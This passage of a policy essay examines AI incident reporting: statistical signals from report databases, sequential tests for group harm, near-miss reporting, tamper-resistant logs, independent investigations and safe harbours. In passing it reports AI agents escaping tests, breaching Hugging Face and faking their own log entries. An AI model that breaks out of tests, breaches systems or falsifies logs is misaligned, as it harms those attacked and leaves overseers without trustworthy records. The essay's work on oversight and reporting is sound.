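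The comparison group can also hide a problem. Suppose another chatbot becomes notorious, and 300 self-harm reports about it are added to the "all other systems" row. Self-harm is then 7.5% of that row, and the first chatbot's ratio drops from 5 to 1.3, which no longer counts as a signal. Drug-safety analysts call this masking. They can reduce it by separately analysing subgroups, such as regions or age groups, but the agency warns that this may not help in small databases, and the AI Incident Database is small by drug-safety standards.

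A signal is a reason for people to read the reports, not a measure of risk. A chatbot that causes ten times as many incidents of every type as its competitors has the same mix of reports, so its ratio is 1 for every type. Disproportionality can therefore help a regulator decide what to investigate at each company, but the regulator can't use it to determine which company is the most dangerous.

### Testing each report as it arrives

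The mix of people who report harm can also be informative. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a test for whether a system harms some groups of users more than others. It needs a stream of individual reports and each group's share of all users. For every group, the test asks whether

share of reports > *β* × share of users,

where *β* is a level that the regulator chooses. With *β* = 2, a group that makes up 10% of users is flagged only if there is strong evidence that it accounts for more than 20% of reports in the long run.

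An ordinary test applied after every new report will eventually give a false alarm by chance, so Dai and colleagues use stopping rules that stay valid however often anyone checks. Their simplest rule flags a group once its number of reports exceeds the level set by *β* plus a safety margin. If there are 29 groups and the regulator accepts a 10% chance of ever wrongly flagging any of them, a group with 10% of users would be flagged if it accounted for 43 of the first 100 reports, or 275 of the first 1,000. The margin shrinks from 23 percentage points at 100 reports to about seven at 1,000.

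Another of their rules works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 for each group and bets that each new report will come from that group. The rule flags a group if the gambler ever turns its $1 into $290. If the group's true share is no higher than *β* allows, the odds are fair or worse for the gambler, so the chance of this happening is at most one in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

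Even a correct alarm may only mean that a group complains more readily. Dai and colleagues handle this with an upper limit, *b*, on how much more readily a group reports than the average user, relative to the harm it suffers. If a group is flagged at *β*, its risk is at least *β*/*b* times the average. For example, with *β* = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. The reports alone can't establish *b*, so someone has to assume it or measure it another way.

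This correction accounts for groups that over-report but not for those that under-report. A group that suffers three times the average harm but reports it half as readily will supply 1.5 times its proportional share of reports, so a test with *β* = 2 will not flag it, however long the test runs.

The tests worked quickly on real data. Dai and colleagues applied them to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the rule and on *β*. This would have been between late February and late April 2021, before studies confirmed the higher risk among young men. But Dai and colleagues selected reports of myocarditis because they already knew it was a problem. In 2021, doctors would first have had to suspect myocarditis from individual cases.

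In their other test, Dai and colleagues used 2019 records of about 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage, to find groups that were often refused despite healthy finances. Nobody had reported these refusals, so they simulated reports under different assumptions about who would complain. With *β* = 1.2, the betting rule raised its first alarm after 403 to 638 reports on average, and the group it flagged was 65% to 70% more likely than average to suffer such a refusal. With *β* = 1.8, the first alarm took about 4,600 to 16,400 reports.

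The rule did well even in a simulation where people with poor finances were the most likely to complain. One group reported up to 2.7 times as readily as average relative to its harm, and because 1.2/2.7 is less than 1, the formula gave no guarantee. The result is encouraging, but it depended on these particular records, so a regulator couldn't count on it elsewhere.

A test like this is useful only if somebody runs it and acts on the result. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) contrasts the US vaccine database, which officials continually monitor for patterns, with a federal database of complaints about financial companies. The complaints database focuses on resolving individual cases, and according to the paper, no enforcement action is known to have come from analysing the complaints together.

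### Near misses, tests and logs

None of these methods can replace a record that nobody kept. On 18 September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposed seven changes to the reporting rules in the EU and US states. Mandatory reporting would extend to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The rules would also require independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to identify which agent took an action, and the preservation of specified data. Governments would pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and the fixes would be checked and the lessons shared with the rest of the industry.

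Near misses are valuable because they happen more often than disasters. They can show a regulator which safeguards keep failing, whereas it might take years for enough disasters to reveal a pattern. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

Aviation shows that a mature reporting system can capture most cases of some types of incident. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compared with a median of 6% for drug reactions. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff, including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. Employees of its air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all the wildlife reports and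 added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

AI developers probably can't expect to reach a 91% reporting rate. A bird strike often leaves a mark on the aircraft, and reporting it seldom means admitting a mistake, whereas an engineer who reports that an agent escaped from a test may be admitting that they set up the test wrongly. The wildlife figure also doesn't show how much the voluntary programmes contributed, because there is no comparison with a system without them. Collecting reports from several kinds of people transfers better to AI. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this is especially important for open models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers can't see what happens afterwards.

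The main objection to requiring reports of near misses is the work involved. As a compromise, companies could send the regulator a count of their minor near misses, and the regulator could choose a random sample for full reports. In the earlier example of 20,000 reports a year, a sample of 200 would cut the reading from 40,000 hours to 400. Companies could not select the most flattering cases, though they could still leave some out of the count.

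A regulator should also avoid penalising companies for reporting many near misses, because they may simply be looking harder for them. Counts will also rise when a rule first takes effect.

Reporting duties that cover training and testing would close a gap that the 2026 break-ins exposed, since the Hugging Face breach and all four Anthropic break-ins began in tests. GovAI notes that the public learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and companies that AI agents had breached. Existing reporting duties did not reliably lead to disclosure.

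Audits and investigations need logs that have been preserved unaltered. According to Hoefer, the federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs. This protection is needed because AI agents can fake log entries, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did in parts of their logs. Companies should also be able to connect a complaint to the right log. OpenAI's users, for example, can include a conversation ID in their feedback, which lets the company find the related activity records, according to Ezell and colleagues.

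Keeping more logs also means keeping more private conversations. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people have found ways to identify individuals in supposedly anonymous data. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting different retention periods for different logs. Most test transcripts contain no private customer information, so companies could keep them for years. They could delete customers' conversations sooner, except those involved in a reported incident.

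### Independent investigations

EU rules did not require an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. GovAI has proposed requiring one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to carry out such investigations. The agency could ask why staff had allowed tests to restart, which METR and Redwood could not do.

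The agency would need its own threshold for investigating cases. If it relied on companies' severity grades, companies would have a reason to grade incidents lower. It could choose some cases itself and a few at random, so that incidents with low grades might still be investigated.

Investigators would also see trade secrets and possibly details that could help an attacker. That is a good reason to withhold some of their findings from publication, but a weaker reason to deny them access. Finding enough skilled investigators with no ties to the companies may be a greater difficulty. Matias and Zhang also call for strong standards on conflicts of interest. METR's concern that criticism might discourage future invitations would matter much less to an agency that could investigate without being invited.

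### Safe harbours and accountability

A candid report explains what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer points out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company an average of $500,000 in lawsuits. If the company hides the incident, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, and the company then pays the same $500,000 plus California's maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected cost of hiding the incident is 10% × $1.5 million, or $150,000, so a company that cared only about money would hide it.

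A regulator could change this by making reporting cheaper or discovery more likely. If a safe harbour cut the legal cost of a reported incident to $100,000, reporting would be the better choice. Without one, the chance of discovery would have to rise above one in three. Audits and preserved logs would raise that chance, and they would also make a safe harbour work better because the company would have more to lose by hiding an incident. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, supports safe harbours and also suggests that developers pay a deposit, which they would get back gradually if they took part in good faith.

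The objection to immunity for companies that report incidents is that a company might use a report to escape responsibility for harm it could have prevented. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would give a law's other duties force. This is a strong argument against broad immunity, because if developers could release a dangerous model, report the deaths and owe nothing, they would have less reason to make it safe.

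This argument is weaker against a narrow safe harbour. A law could prevent a regulator from fining a company over a near miss it reported promptly, while leaving victims free to sue over injuries. It could also withdraw protection from anyone who hid or falsified evidence. Lawmakers would have to define "promptly" and "near miss" carefully, and companies would still face lawsuits in the severe cases they are most tempted to hide. In those cases, a legal duty to report and a good chance of being caught matter more than protection.

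Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom serve both learning and accountability well, because people are reluctant to confess to an agency that can fine them. They suggest that one body could collect voluntary reports in confidence, as the FAA's programmes do, while another handles mandatory reports and enforcement. The two systems have to be separate in practice as well as on paper. NIST has published slides warning against arrangements in which sharing information accidentally triggers another legal duty to report.

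Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to check either body's work, because researchers who can't see the reports can't tell whether incidents are becoming rarer or whether officials acted on a warning. The voluntary body could publish anonymised descriptions, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so readers may guess which one a description concerns. It could reduce this risk by waiting and combining several cases, but it would then warn other developers later. If a flaw could cause harm within days, the body would have to warn them immediately and accept that the company might be recognised.
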